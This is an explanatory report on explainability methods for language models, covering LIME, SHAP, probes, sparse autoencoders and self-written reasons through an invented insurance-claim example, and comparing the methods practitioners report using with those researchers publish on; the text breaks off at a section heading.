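# Explainability methods for language models: what practitioners use and what researchers propose

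## What it means to explain a language model

A language model is a neural network that takes text as input and assigns probabilities to pieces of text, such as the next word. Companies use such models to sort letters, summarise records, answer customers and write software. Training, rather than a programmer, sets the millions or billions of numbers (parameters, or weights) that determine how a model behaves, and even its developers cannot tell from those numbers why a given text led to a given answer. Explainability is the field that tries to work out why. Its methods differ a good deal in what they produce and in what they need from the model. Practitioners, meaning people who build, deploy, validate or rely on language models at work, tend to use different methods from those researchers now publish on.

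In an invented example, a policyholder writes to a home insurer that a kitchen pipe burst in March, and mentions that the flat had been empty since December. A model processes the letter and outputs a rejection. The policyholder, the claims handler who signs the decision and the engineer who maintains the model all want to know why, for different reasons. The example is plausible, since *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing* (Dhaini, Müller and colleagues, 2025) quotes a data scientist who found explanation methods helpful for seeing why a model accepted or rejected a claim.

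### From a letter to a decision

Software first splits the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and looks up a list of numbers for each one. The model passes these lists through a stack of layers. At each layer, an operation called attention adds information from other tokens to each token's list, and further arithmetic then changes the list. A token's list at a given layer is called its activation. In a model that writes text, a last step converts the final activation into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes the whole computation.

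*What Shapes Brain Alignment of Large Language Models during Dialogue?* (2026) describes a model with about 8 billion parameters, 32 layers, 4,096 activation values per token at each layer and a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens. Processing a 500-token letter would produce about 65 million activation values, none of them labeled.

Many explanation methods also use gradients. A gradient measures how much an output, such as the probability of rejection, would change if one of the input numbers changed slightly. Computing gradients requires access to the model's weights. A company with API-only access cannot compute them, because it uses the model through a provider's interface that returns outputs but no weights, gradients or activations.

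The insurer could build its system in two ways. It could take a pre-trained model such as the one in Devlin, Chang and colleagues' *BERT* (2018), add one output layer, and train it further on old letters that staff had marked "accept" or "reject". The resulting classifier gives each letter one label with one probability, say 0.91 for "reject", so there is a single number to explain. Or the insurer could send the letter and the policy wording to a chat model, with an instruction to decide the claim and write a reply. A chat model generates its answer one token at a time, choosing each token based on all the text so far. A 200-token reply takes 200 such choices, each among a hundred thousand or more candidates. The survey *Explainability for Large Language Models* (2023) treats the two set-ups separately because researchers have proposed different kinds of explanation for each.

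The question "why this output?" becomes ambiguous when the output is generated text. *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (Nguyen, 2026) gives the example of a model that translates "The dog is black" as "Le chien est noir". If the question is which tokens helped to predict "noir", much of the credit goes to "Le chien est", which the model had just produced. If the question is which word of the prompt accounts for the meaning of "noir", the answer is "black". In Nguyen's tests on 120 factual questions, the model's own earlier tokens received 29% of the total score and the question itself only 25%. It would be wrong to read those scores as a measure of how much the prompt mattered. The insurer's engineer could make the same mistake with a reply that opens "We regret that we must reject your claim". Most of the score for "reject" might go to "regret", and the engineer might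 conclude that the policyholder's letter hardly mattered.

Explaining generation also takes more computation than explaining classification. Some methods alter the input and run the model again. A classifier only has to return a probability each time, but a chat model may have to write a whole new reply. *RoPE-LIME* (2026) cites this extra computation and the unlimited range of possible outputs as the reasons such methods are hard to carry over from classifiers.

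### Five kinds of answer

For the rejected claim, five families of methods would return five rather different things:

- Word scores: LIME and SHAP remove or change words in the letter, run the model on each altered version, and turn the changes in output into a number per word, perhaps +0.31 for "empty" and −0.05 for "pipe".
- Saliency highlights: the letter comes back with some words shaded darker than others, and the shading reflects gradients or attention weights inside the model.
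- A probe: a small classifier, which an engineer has trained on the model's activations to predict one chosen property, gives a probability of 0.97 that the letter describes an unoccupied home.
- Internal features: a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites an activation as a few active features out of many, yields a short list that people have labelled "vacant buildings", "water damage" and "apology".
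- A written reason: the model generates a sentence such as "The policy does not cover homes that stand empty for more than 60 days."

Word scores and saliency highlights are both forms of feature attribution, which scores each part of the input by its influence on the output. LIME and SHAP are called perturbation-based methods because they change the input and observe how the output changes. A reason that the model writes for its own output is called a self-explanation.

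All of these are called "explanations", but they differ in source, level of detail, format and intended use, as Hong and Roth (2026) observe in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*. They also concern different parts of the system. In Calderon and Reichart's (2024) classification, from *On Behalf of the Stakeholders*, feature attribution and written reasons relate the input to the output, probing relates the input to the model's internal state, and mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out a model's computation from its components, relates internal parts to one another. Research on sparse autoencoders is part of mechanistic interpretability.

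A probe therefore doesn't establish whether information about an empty home had anything to do with the rejection, which the policyholder cares about. The 0.97 shows only that the activations contain this information. In *Towards Faithful Model Explanation in NLP*, Lyu, Apidianaki and Callison-Burch (2024) stress that a model may not use what it encodes, and cite an experiment in which language models encoded the tense and number of words even though neither was relevant to the task.

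### Post-hoc, local and global explanations

Post-hoc methods explain an existing model without changing how it works. According to *Applied Explainability for Large Language Models* (2026), most explainability techniques for language models are post-hoc. The alternative is a model simple enough to read. For example, a claims department could use a table that assigns points for an empty home and for an earlier claim, and anyone could check the sum. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) argued that high-stakes decisions call for such models, and that explaining opaque ones is likely to perpetuate bad practices. This advice is hard to follow for free text. In *Position*, which Rudin co-wrote, Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) still prefer readable models where feasible, but acknowledge that there is no known readable version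 of a language model and that post-hoc methods are often the only tools available.

Written reasons are hard to classify as intrinsic or post-hoc. Calderon and Reichart class them as intrinsic, presumably because the model that decides also writes them. But Moshkovitz and colleagues class chain of thought, the step-by-step text that a model generates before its answer, as post-hoc. When the model writes the text seems to matter more than the label. A reason that the insurer requests after the rejection cannot have influenced it, whereas text that the model generates beforehand is part of the input it uses to compute the decision.

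A local explanation accounts for a single output, while a global one describes the model's behaviour over many inputs. The policyholder needs a local explanation, but an auditor who wants to know whether the model treats older claimants differently needs a global one. Even many local explanations may not provide that, because the word "empty" may determine the output for this letter and have no effect on the next thousand. Calderon and Reichart class feature attribution as local, and probing and mechanistic interpretability as global, although a trained probe also gives a result for each letter. *Explainability of Large Language Models* (2025) uses a very broad category of local explanations that includes retrieval-augmented generation, in which a model answers from documents retrieved by a search.

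### Faithfulness and plausibility

Plausibility is how convincing an explanation looks to a person, and faithfulness is how accurately it reflects what produced the output. An explanation can be plausible but unfaithful. Suppose a language model rejects an insurance claim letter, and the written reason is that the flat stood empty too long. The claims handler finds this convincing because it matches the policy. But the model would have rejected the letter even without any mention of an empty flat, because it was full of spelling mistakes, and such letters had usually failed in the old decisions used for training.

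Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, criticized many papers for conflating plausibility with faithfulness and argued that this was dangerous. In their example, a judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the attached explanation to be the model's actual reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome in that setting. The harm is smaller in the insurance case, where the policyholder appeals with electricity bills to prove that somebody was living in the flat, and the model rejects the claim again.

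Lyu and colleagues use two extreme cases to distinguish faithfulness from plausibility. A printout of all the model's weights would be perfectly faithful but useless to readers. If someone asked claims handlers which words would sway them and presented their answer as the model's explanation, every handler would find it plausible, even though it had nothing to do with the model.

People cannot tell whether an explanation is faithful just by looking at it. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that anyone who understood the model well enough to recognise a faithful explanation would not need the explanation. An explanation that looks odd may still be faithful. If the highest word scores in the letter fall on "the" and "a", the scores may be wrong, or the model may really be relying on those words, perhaps because of some accident of the training data.

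An explanation can improve people's decisions without being faithful to how the model reached its answer. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would learn to distrust answers with highlighted punctuation, and their decisions would improve, even though the highlights wouldn't show how the model reached any answer. Such a tool could still be worth having, but usefulness and faithfulness need separate tests.

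Full faithfulness is probably impossible. An explanation simple enough for a person to understand will, on some inputs, differ from what the model did. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that it makes more sense to ask whether a method is faithful enough for a particular model, task or kind of input. Researchers have not agreed on how to measure degrees of faithfulness, and Lyu and colleagues found that different tests often give conflicting results.

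### "Explainability" and "interpretability"

The name of the field is unsettled. Dhaini and colleagues interviewed 15 practitioners and researchers, seven of whom used "explainability" and "interpretability" interchangeably. Ten associated explainability with the reasons for a model's output, and ten associated interpretability with the model's inner workings.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) also distinguishes explainability from interpretability, but nearly the other way round. NIST (2021) argued that they are distinct requirements for machine learning systems. In NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), part of a risk framework now under revision, explainability covers the mechanism, or "how" a system reached a decision, and interpretability covers "why" it did so and what the output means to the user. Rudin distinguishes interpretable models, which people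 can follow by design, from black boxes, which somebody has to explain afterwards. Lyu and colleagues treat the two words as synonyms, as do Jacovi and Goldberg. Zhong (2026), in *GFGE*, still finds the terminology inconsistent.

This confusion could matter if a contract required the insurer's model to be "interpretable". Rudin's sense of the word would probably exclude all language models, while NIST's might require only a clear description of why the model rejected the letter.

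This report uses "explainability" and "interpretability" to mean the same thing, and uses "explainability" by default. It keeps the usual name "mechanistic interpretability", though researchers also use that term loosely. In *Mechanistic?*, Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024) identify four meanings, which range from the discovery of causal mechanisms inside a network to any research on interpreting AI. Chris Olah, then at OpenAI, coined the term in 2020 to distinguish the analysis of circuits, groups of components that together carry out a task, from saliency methods.

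### Methods older than chat models

Many of the tools now in use predate the systems that people most want explained. LIME appeared in February 2016 in Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin's *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), and *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016) followed in October. Two more methods followed in 2017: Integrated Gradients, a saliency method, in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017), and SHAP, in Lundberg and Lee's *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017). BERT, released in October 2018, suited these methods well because a classifier built on it has one output to explain. OpenAI opened ChatGPT to the public on 30 November 2022, more than five years after the SHAP paper (HISTORY.com, *ChatGPT, the generative AI chatbot, is released*, 2025). Explanation software has been slow to support text generation. Dhaini and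 colleagues' interviewees wanted toolkits that could handle it, because the existing ones covered only a fixed set of classification tasks.

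## What practitioners use and what researchers publish

People who explain models at work mostly report using word scores such as SHAP and LIME, while recent conference papers are more often about sparse autoencoders and mechanistic interpretability. Most of the evidence for this gap comes from three studies: a set of interviews, a survey paired with a count of conference papers, and a comparison of papers from language-processing research with papers from other academic fields. The studies agree on the direction of the gap, but its size is much less certain because the samples of people are small and include many "practitioners" who work at universities.

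### Interviews about explaining language models

Dhaini and colleagues wrote to 94 experts in explainable language processing. Fourteen were interested, and a referral added one more. The 15 interviews took place over Zoom between December 2023 and September 2024. Seven participants were data scientists, two were machine-learning engineers, and one oversaw models at a Canadian financial firm. The other five were university researchers, whom Dhaini and colleagues included to compare them with the practitioners.

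The paper reports ten industry experts in its description of the sample, but nine practitioners and six people from research institutions in its limitations section. The discrepancy may come from a data scientist at a start-up's research and development lab, who could belong to either group.

Eight of the 15 interviewees said they had used SHAP, seven LIME, and six gradient-based methods such as Integrated Gradients. Attention-based saliency scores, explainable word embeddings and decision trees (which people can read directly) each received one mention. Interviewees generally used these other methods alongside SHAP or LIME, to get a different kind of explanation or to compare results. Dhaini and colleagues record no mention of sparse autoencoders, probes or reasons written by the model itself.

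They also report that every interviewee had used SHAP, LIME or both. Since eight and seven add up to 15, this can be true only if nobody had used both; otherwise, some interviewees must have used neither. The discrepancy is small and does not change the overall finding.

Most of the applications that interviewees described were classification tasks, such as detecting hate speech, depression and misinformation, and matching CVs to jobs. Dhaini and colleagues point out that SHAP and LIME suit such tasks, which may explain part of their popularity in the sample. Three of those four examples came from the university researchers. The interviews therefore provide little evidence about how companies explain chat models, even though they began a year after the release of ChatGPT. Dhaini and colleagues expect practitioners to rely less on SHAP and LIME as they adopt larger models, and plan to study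 this in future work.

Eleven of the 15 interviewees said that the methods they used were not sufficient for their goals, and four said that they were. By the larger count of practitioners, ten interviewees were industry experts and five were academics, so at least six of the industry experts found their methods insufficient. "Sufficient" is a demanding standard, however. A data scientist might find SHAP useful for debugging and still be unable to satisfy a client with it. In the survey by Moshkovitz and colleagues, 26 of 34 respondents said that explanation methods had helped them moderately or significantly, though most of them could still have wanted something better.

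Dhaini and colleagues interviewed only people with experience in both language processing and explainability. Their results describe which methods such people use, but cannot show how many companies deploy language models without any explanation method. Even in this group, three of the 15 said their projects had treated explainability as neither a requirement nor an additional feature.

### Many practitioners have no standard method

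A second interview study has a sample closer to industry but covers machine learning in general. For *How do ML practitioners perceive explainability?*, Habiba, Habib and colleagues (2024) interviewed 14 practitioners from 11 companies, nine of them German, after excluding two PhD students for lack of industry experience. Nine of the practitioners worked for companies that sell AI systems, for uses such as demand forecasting, online retail and autonomous driving. Only three of the 14 listed language processing among their areas of expertise.

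Habiba and colleagues describe SHAP and LIME as frequently used, but they link five of their 14 participants to Shapley values, which SHAP estimates, and name only one who used LIME. Their table of practices lists "no standard practices" for eight participants, although two of those eight mentioned Shapley values elsewhere in their interviews.

The other answers varied. One participant built custom dashboards for different audiences, another paired an opaque system with statistics calculated after each decision, and others used plots, rules or "what if" examples. Habiba and colleagues conclude that practitioners apply only a limited number of the techniques in the research literature. For many of these companies, the realistic alternative to SHAP may have been an improvised chart rather than sparse autoencoders.

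### A survey of users and a count of papers

Moshkovitz and colleagues measured both what practitioners use and what researchers publish. To measure use, they asked people with direct experience of explanation methods to describe a recent project. Forty-three people responded. The main results exclude nine of them who had used only models that are readable by design and so had no experience with post-hoc methods.

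Of the other 34 respondents, 24 (70.6%) had used feature attribution and four (11.8%) had used mechanistic interpretability. Ten had used concept-based explanations, which describe a model's behaviour in terms of ideas such as "water damage" instead of individual words. Eight had used explanations based on large language models. Respondents could choose several answers.

It would be misleading to call this a survey of practitioners, because 24 of the 34 respondents (70.6%) worked in academia and only six (17.6%) worked in industry. Just ten respondents worked outside academia, so at least 14 of the 24 who had used feature attribution must have been academics. Respondents were also asked which methods they "did use / study", so a doctoral student writing a thesis on SHAP would give the same answer as a bank employee who relies on it every day.

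The figure for mechanistic interpretability is also imprecise. Even if the sample were random, four positive answers out of 34 would be compatible with a true share of about 5% to 27%. It was not random, and Moshkovitz and colleagues note that people who had found explanations useful may have been more inclined to take part. The survey also covered models other than language models.

Feature attribution was popular as a category, but its 24 mentions were spread over 16 techniques, and none dominated. Respondents named 40 distinct methods in total. The evidence that practitioners favour SHAP and LIME comes mainly from the interviews.

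Moshkovitz and colleagues analysed 617 explainability papers from NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, three major machine-learning conferences. They searched abstracts for words such as "interpretability", then used Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google language model, to pick out the relevant papers and answer 20 yes-or-no questions about each, such as whether the paper claimed to be primarily about mechanistic interpretability. When they answered a random sample of 25 questions by hand, their answers matched the model's on 88%. The paper's text gives the period as 2023 to 2024, but its detailed results also include ICLR 2025.

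They ran the same analysis on two specialised conferences from 2025: ACL, for language processing, and CVPR, for computer vision. The results are as follows:

| What Moshkovitz and colleagues counted | Feature attribution | Concept-based, including sparse autoencoders | Mechanistic interpretability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 34 users of explanation methods | 70.6% | 29.4% | 11.8% |
| 617 papers at NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR | 18% | 31% | 19% |
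| ACL 2025 papers | 8.9% | 25.0% | 26.8% |
| CVPR 2025 papers | 23.1% | 42.3% | 7.7% |

A paper can belong to more than one category. Moshkovitz and colleagues suspect that many papers on sparse autoencoders describe their work as mechanistic interpretability, so adding the last two columns would count some papers twice.

At the three machine-learning conferences, feature attribution and mechanistic interpretability had nearly equal shares. The difference between 18% and 19% is too small to be meaningful, because the language model and the human checkers disagreed on about one answer in eight. Between the two editions counted for each conference, the share of mechanistic interpretability rose from 17.7% to 23.4% at NeurIPS, from 7.9% to 17.3% at ICML, and from 19.6% to 30.1% at ICLR. Feature attribution fell from 18.4% to 11.1% at NeurIPS and barely changed at the other two. It still had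 a larger share than mechanistic interpretability at ICML in 2024.

The ACL result is the most relevant to language models, but it comes from very few papers. Moshkovitz and colleagues identified 108 explainability papers at the conference. The topic percentages do not give whole numbers of papers out of 108, but they do out of 56, which would mean about five papers on feature attribution and 15 on mechanistic interpretability. ICLR 2025 gives a steadier estimate because its percentages fit a larger total of 163 papers, with about 25 on feature attribution and 49 on mechanistic interpretability, a ratio of about 1 to 2.

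### Six to one, and one to three

Taken at face value, these figures imply that feature attribution is about 18 times as prominent among users as among papers, relative to mechanistic interpretability. In reported use, feature attribution leads by 24 people to 4, or 6 to 1. At ACL 2025, it trails by 8.9% to 26.8%, or about 1 to 3.

That factor of 18 should not be taken literally, because the two ratios measure different things. Survey respondents could list every method they had used in a project, whereas the paper count classified each paper only by its main subject. For example, a university group might train a new sparse autoencoder on insurance letters and check one result with gradient-based word scores. A member answering the survey would tick both feature attribution and a category for the autoencoder, but the group's paper would probably count only towards the autoencoder.

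The comparison also puts older methods at a disadvantage. An insurer's engineer can run SHAP on rejected claims every week without anyone writing a paper about it. Researchers publish on a method when they have something new to say about it, which happens less often with a technique from 2017 than with one from 2024. Any established tool is therefore likely to have a low share of papers, however widely people use it.

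Moshkovitz and colleagues class sparse autoencoders as concept-based explanations, so the 11.8% for mechanistic interpretability may not include everyone who had used one. Feature attribution would still lead if the two categories were combined, because it had 24 users and they had at most 14 between them (ten for concept-based explanations and four for mechanistic interpretability). At ACL, feature attribution already trails mechanistic interpretability, and adding concept-based papers to the latter would widen the gap.

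The direction of the gap stays the same under different definitions, but its size changes. If two more of the 34 respondents had used mechanistic interpretability, feature attribution users would have outnumbered mechanistic interpretability users 4 to 1 instead of 6 to 1.

### The same measure inside and outside language processing

A fairer comparison would classify both sides the same way. Calderon and Reichart come closest, although both of their groups consist of academic papers. They retrieved 14,676 papers through Semantic Scholar, a search engine for research literature, and used Gemini 1.5 Pro to read the titles and abstracts. Filtering left 2,009 papers from 2015 to 2024, of which 1,495 came from language processing and computer science and 514 from other fields, such as medicine, psychology, neuroscience and economics.

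Calderon and Reichart had the language model assign each paper one type of explanation method three times, and they kept the majority answer. One of them then labelled a random 100 papers by hand and agreed with the model's choice of method type in 92% of cases. They also separated papers that used large language models (LLMs) from those that did not by searching abstracts for terms such as "ChatGPT" and "Llama". Papers that used only smaller models such as BERT fall into the "no LLM" group.

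The table shows their results for the two years up to mid-2024. It leaves out some smaller categories.

| Type of method, as a share of papers | Language processing, no LLM | Language processing, LLM | Other fields, no LLM | Other fields, LLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature attribution other than LIME and SHAP | 37.4% | 19.4% | 41.9% | 24.3% |
| LIME and SHAP | 6.3% | 3.3% | 17.5% | 4.3% |
| Probing | 11.4% | 10.6% | 6.9% | 3.5% |
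| Mechanistic interpretability, including sparse autoencoders | 10.6% | 15.2% | 2.5% | 2.6% |
| Written explanations | 10.9% | 30.8% | 6.2% | 48.7% |

If LIME and SHAP are counted with the other attribution methods, attribution leads mechanistic interpretability among papers that use LLMs by about 1.5 to 1 in language processing and about 11 to 1 in other fields. That roughly sevenfold difference is much smaller than the factor of 18 but still large. Among papers that don't use LLMs, the ratios are about 4 to 1 and 24 to 1, a sixfold difference.

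The numbers for other fields are also small. The percentages in the last column fit a total of about 115 papers, so the 2.6% for mechanistic interpretability would be three papers. Over the whole period from 2015 to 2024, Calderon and Reichart found nine papers on mechanistic interpretability outside language processing, compared with 249 on LIME, SHAP and other attribution methods. A few misclassified papers could change the ratio considerably, but mechanistic interpretability would still have far fewer papers than attribution.

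Calderon and Reichart treat most people in language processing as developers and most people in other fields as non-developers, though they acknowledge exceptions. "Other fields" here does not mean industry. A psychiatrist who runs SHAP on a model that processes patients' messages uses explanation methods in much the same way as a claims department, but has research questions, time to experiment and a reason to publish, all of which the claims department may lack.

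In neuroscience, 64% of the papers used probing, mostly to compare a language model's activations with recordings of brain activity. These researchers want to learn about the brain and don't need to explain the model's output, so their papers aren't evidence that people who deploy language models want probing.

Written explanations show the largest change in the table. In other fields, their share was 6.2% among papers without LLMs and 48.7% among papers with them. Calderon and Reichart attribute this growth partly to convenience, since a user can get a written explanation with a simple prompt. LIME and SHAP fell from 17.5% of papers without LLMs to 4.3% of papers with them. The proportion of papers in other fields that used an LLM rose from 18.2% in 2023 to 50.7% in 2024.

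This shift may partly reflect the kind of work people do with LLMs. Chat model users already receive text, and step-by-step reasoning may come with the answer whether or not they wanted an explanation. Still, judging by the figures, the typical user's method seems to depend heavily on the model, with SHAP and LIME used for classifiers and written reasons for chat models. Mechanistic interpretability remains at about 2.5% in other fields with either kind of model.

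Evidence that companies have made the same move is weaker. In a survey by Moshkovitz and colleagues, eight of the 34 respondents had used LLM-based explanations and four had used mechanistic interpretability. However, most of the respondents were academics, and the LLM-based category may include explanations that an LLM writes about another model.

### Using a method and proposing one

Dhaini and colleagues found that the researchers and industry experts they interviewed used the same tools, and concluded that the two groups were aligned. On this reading, both groups use feature attribution when they need an explanation, so practitioners are not lagging behind researchers. The gap would instead be between the methods people use and the methods they propose in papers.

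The survey by Moshkovitz and colleagues is stronger evidence than the interviews that academics as a whole have not abandoned feature attribution for the methods that now fill conference programmes. At least 14 of the 24 academics surveyed had used or studied feature attribution in a recent project, and at most four had worked on mechanistic interpretability.

According to Moshkovitz and colleagues, 77% of the papers from the three machine-learning conferences proposed a new method as their main contribution. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (2026) argues that interpretability researchers get too little reward for demonstrating practical value, and that the field lacks clear measures of success like the benchmark scores used in the rest of machine learning. Under these incentives, a researcher has much more reason to publish a new kind of sparse autoencoder than a report on using SHAP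 at a bank, even if the bank would find the report more useful.

The agreement that Dhaini and colleagues observed is weaker evidence, because it may result from how they chose interviewees. They looked for people with experience of applied explainable language processing, and several of the academics were working on detection tasks much like those in industry. A specialist in mechanistic interpretability might not have fitted the study. The sample also included only five university researchers. If 20% of academics in the field used mechanistic methods, a random group of five would contain none of them about a third of the time.

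The distinction between using and proposing methods explains well why the survey and the conference papers differ. It also fits the results of Calderon and Reichart, if papers from medicine or economics mostly apply existing methods. But the practical problem remains. When researchers work on methods that neither practitioners nor most academics use in their projects, they pay less attention to the weaknesses of the methods in use. Of the 15 people Dhaini and colleagues interviewed, 11 considered those methods insufficient.

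### Which researchers, and how recent

The researchers who have moved to mechanistic interpretability remain a small group in the academic literature as a whole. In *Unboxing the Black Box*, Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025) searched Web of Science, a database of scholarly publications, and found 1,963 publications from 2024 under "explainable artificial intelligence" and 23 under "mechanistic interpretability".

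This comparison exaggerates the difference, because "explainable artificial intelligence" covers a whole field and models of every kind, while "mechanistic interpretability" is one approach within it. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka also explain that their search missed relevant work because many researchers study the internal computation of models without calling it mechanistic interpretability. Much of the work also appears on blogs and forums that the database does not cover. Still, it would take a great deal of missing work to close a gap of 85 to 1. Researchers have turned towards model internals mainly at the leading machine-learning and language-processing conferences, and much of academia has not followed.

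The shift toward mechanistic interpretability at those conferences is also recent. In the language-processing papers that Calderon and Reichart collected up to mid-2024, attribution was still more common than mechanistic interpretability, even among papers that used LLMs. By ACL 2025, attribution had fallen well behind. The size of the change is uncertain because the two studies define their categories differently, but other counts show similar growth. According to *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* (2026), mechanistic interpretability reached 100 papers across three venues in 2025, a 3.7-fold increase, and could reach 300 to 500 papers a year by 2027.

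Part of the gap may therefore be a delay in adoption. The interviews by Dhaini and colleagues ended in September 2024, before most of this growth, and data scientists in 2023 were unlikely to be using techniques that researchers were only beginning to develop. If delay were the whole explanation, companies' use of mechanistic methods should have risen noticeably since then, but none of these studies can show whether it has.

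No larger survey of the methods people use to explain language models seems to have appeared in 2026. A newer interview study, *ExCritique* (2026), is about how people judge explanations written by language models and models that also process images. Its nine "practitioners and researchers" were five research scientists at large technology companies, two PhD students and two professors. Three had never had to assess the quality of explanations directly, and answered from similar work such as evaluating translations or summaries.

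There is very little direct evidence about industry. Dhaini and colleagues interviewed nine or ten people from companies, Habiba and colleagues interviewed 14 practitioners, one of them in policymaking, and six of the people Moshkovitz and colleagues surveyed worked in industry. Together that is about 30 people, many of whom were not explaining language models. A survey of UK financial firms has a larger industry sample, but it too covers all kinds of machine learning.

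## Word importance by removing words: LIME and SHAP

LIME and SHAP both remove words from the input and rerun the model, but they differ in how they combine the results of many removals into one score per word. Neither method needs gradients or activations, so both work on any classifier that returns a probability.

### LIME fits a simple model around one text

Ribeiro and colleagues designed LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) on the assumption that a model too complicated to describe as a whole may still behave simply for texts close to a given one. For the insurance letter, LIME would work as follows:

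1. It represents the letter as a list of ones and zeros, with one entry per distinct word. A 1 means that the word is present.
2. It creates several thousand altered versions. For each version it picks at random how many words to keep, and then which ones.
3. It runs the classifier on every version and records the probability of "reject".
4. It weights each version by its closeness to the original. The weight is exp(−D²/σ²), where the distance D grows with the share of words removed, and σ sets how fast the weight falls.
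5. It selects a fixed number of words, perhaps ten, using Lasso, a form of regression that sets most coefficients to zero. It then fits a linear model to those words by weighted least squares.

The coefficients are the explanation. A coefficient of +0.31 for "empty" means that keeping this word raised the probability of rejection by about 0.31 in versions close to the original letter.

Ribeiro and colleagues showed how LIME can expose a bad classifier. They trained one to tell newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it classified 94% of the test posts correctly. For one post, LIME gave high scores to "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. The classifier had learned a coincidence in the data that would not help it on other texts, and its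 test accuracy did not show this.

"Why Should I Trust You?", the paper that introduced LIME, acknowledges that no short list of coefficients will describe the model's behaviour well if that behaviour is far from linear even near the original text. LIME can measure how well its linear model fits the sampled versions of the text, so a user can check the fit before relying on the scores.

### SHAP averages over every order

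SHAP borrows a rule from game theory. In 1953 Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to divide the earnings of a team among its members according to what each one adds. Lundberg and Lee treat the words as the team and the model's output as the earnings. If F is the set of all n words, and v(S) is the output when only the words in S are present, the Shapley value of word i is:

φ(i) = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i added) − v(S) ]

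The sum runs over every subset S of the other words. The first bracket is a weight equal to the probability that exactly the words in S come before word i when all the words are added one at a time in random order. The second bracket is the change in output when word i is added to the words in S. The Shapley value is therefore the average change in output from adding word i, over all possible orders.

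Take a sentiment classifier and the text "not good". Suppose the probability of "positive" is 0.5 with no words, 0.4 for "not" alone, 0.9 for "good" alone and 0.1 for "not good". Two words can arrive in two orders:

| Order of arrival | Change due to "not" | Change due to "good" |
|---|---|---|
| "not", then "good" | 0.4 − 0.5 = −0.1 | 0.1 − 0.4 = −0.3 |
| "good", then "not" | 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8 | 0.9 − 0.5 = +0.4 |
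| Average (Shapley value) | −0.45 | +0.05 |

The two values add up to −0.40, which is the change from 0.5 with no words to 0.1 with both. Lundberg and Lee call this property local accuracy. They also require that an absent feature gets a score of zero, and that a feature's score never falls when the model changes so that the feature contributes more. They proved that, among methods that explain an output as a sum of one score per feature, only Shapley values satisfy all three conditions. LIME's weights are chosen by rule of thumb, so its scores may not satisfy these conditions.

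For texts of ordinary length, SHAP has to approximate. It can sample random orders and average the changes over them. Kernel SHAP instead fits a weighted linear model to altered texts, much as LIME does, but with weights that Lundberg and Lee derived from the Shapley formula. These weights are largest for texts missing very few words or almost all of them. In a ten-word text, a version missing one word gets 70 times the weight of a version missing five. LIME, by contrast, gives nearly empty texts very little weight.

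### What one score per word hides

Adding "good" raised the probability by 0.4 when the word stood alone and lowered it by 0.3 when it followed "not". Its score of +0.05 matches neither change, and a reader who sees only that score might conclude that the word hardly mattered.

The scores don't show the interaction between the words. Alone, "not" changes the output by −0.1 and "good" changes it by +0.4, so without any interaction, the two together would raise it by 0.3, to 0.8. The actual output is 0.1, or 0.7 lower. SHAP splits this −0.7 equally, giving −0.35 to each word, and readers can't recover the split from the final scores.

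LIME can give a different answer for the same four probabilities. If it gave the empty text almost no weight, its linear fit would assign about −0.8 to "not" and −0.3 to "good". A claims handler would then read that "good" counted against a positive label, whereas SHAP gives it a small positive value. Both results are correct by their own definitions, which is one reason explanation methods can disagree about the same output. LIME describes what happens close to the full text, while SHAP averages over every order in which the words could be added to an empty text.

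Some newer methods score combinations of words as well as single words. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) runs a model on randomly masked inputs, trains decision trees to predict the outputs, and extracts the important combinations from the trees. In tests on film reviews, two question-answering datasets and captioned images, its explanations predicted the model's output on masked inputs about 15% to 25% better on average than explanations with one score per feature. The paper also cites earlier tests in which SHAP scores did worse at this than a constant guess. That comparison is a little unfair to SHAP, because its scores are meant to divide one output among the features, not to predict the output when half the text is gone. But people tend to read the scores as such predictions.

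Finding combinations takes many runs of the model. Butler and colleagues report that SPEX, an older method, needs about 20,000 runs for an input with 100 features, and that ProxySPEX needs about a tenth as many. The sampling rule in their experiments still works out to 4,096 to 16,384 runs for a 256-word film review.

### How many times the model has to run

Exact Shapley values require the model's output for every subset of the words, and n words have 2ⁿ subsets. That is 4 for two words, about a million for 20 words, and roughly 10¹⁵⁰ for a 500-word letter. Sampling lets the user choose how many subsets to run, but the scores are less accurate.

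In 2016, Ribeiro and colleagues could explain a prediction by a random forest of 1,000 decision trees in under three seconds on a laptop, by running the model on 5,000 samples. Explaining a prediction by an image-recognition network took about ten minutes. By default, LIME still uses thousands of samples regardless of the length of the text. *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models* (Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues, 2024) describes this as potentially prohibitive for large language models.

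Suppose the insurer sends a chat model a 2,000-token prompt containing the letter and the policy. A thousand sampled calls would use up to 2 million input tokens, or about half that if the method deletes half of the text on average. At an assumed price of $1 per million input tokens, the calls would cost up to $2. If the model also writes a 200-token reply each time, the output would add $1 at an assumed $5 per million tokens. Three dollars is not much for one disputed claim, but explaining 10,000 letters would cost up to $30,000. At any token price, an explanation that takes a thousand calls can cost up to a thousand times as much as the decision it explains.

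### Texts with holes

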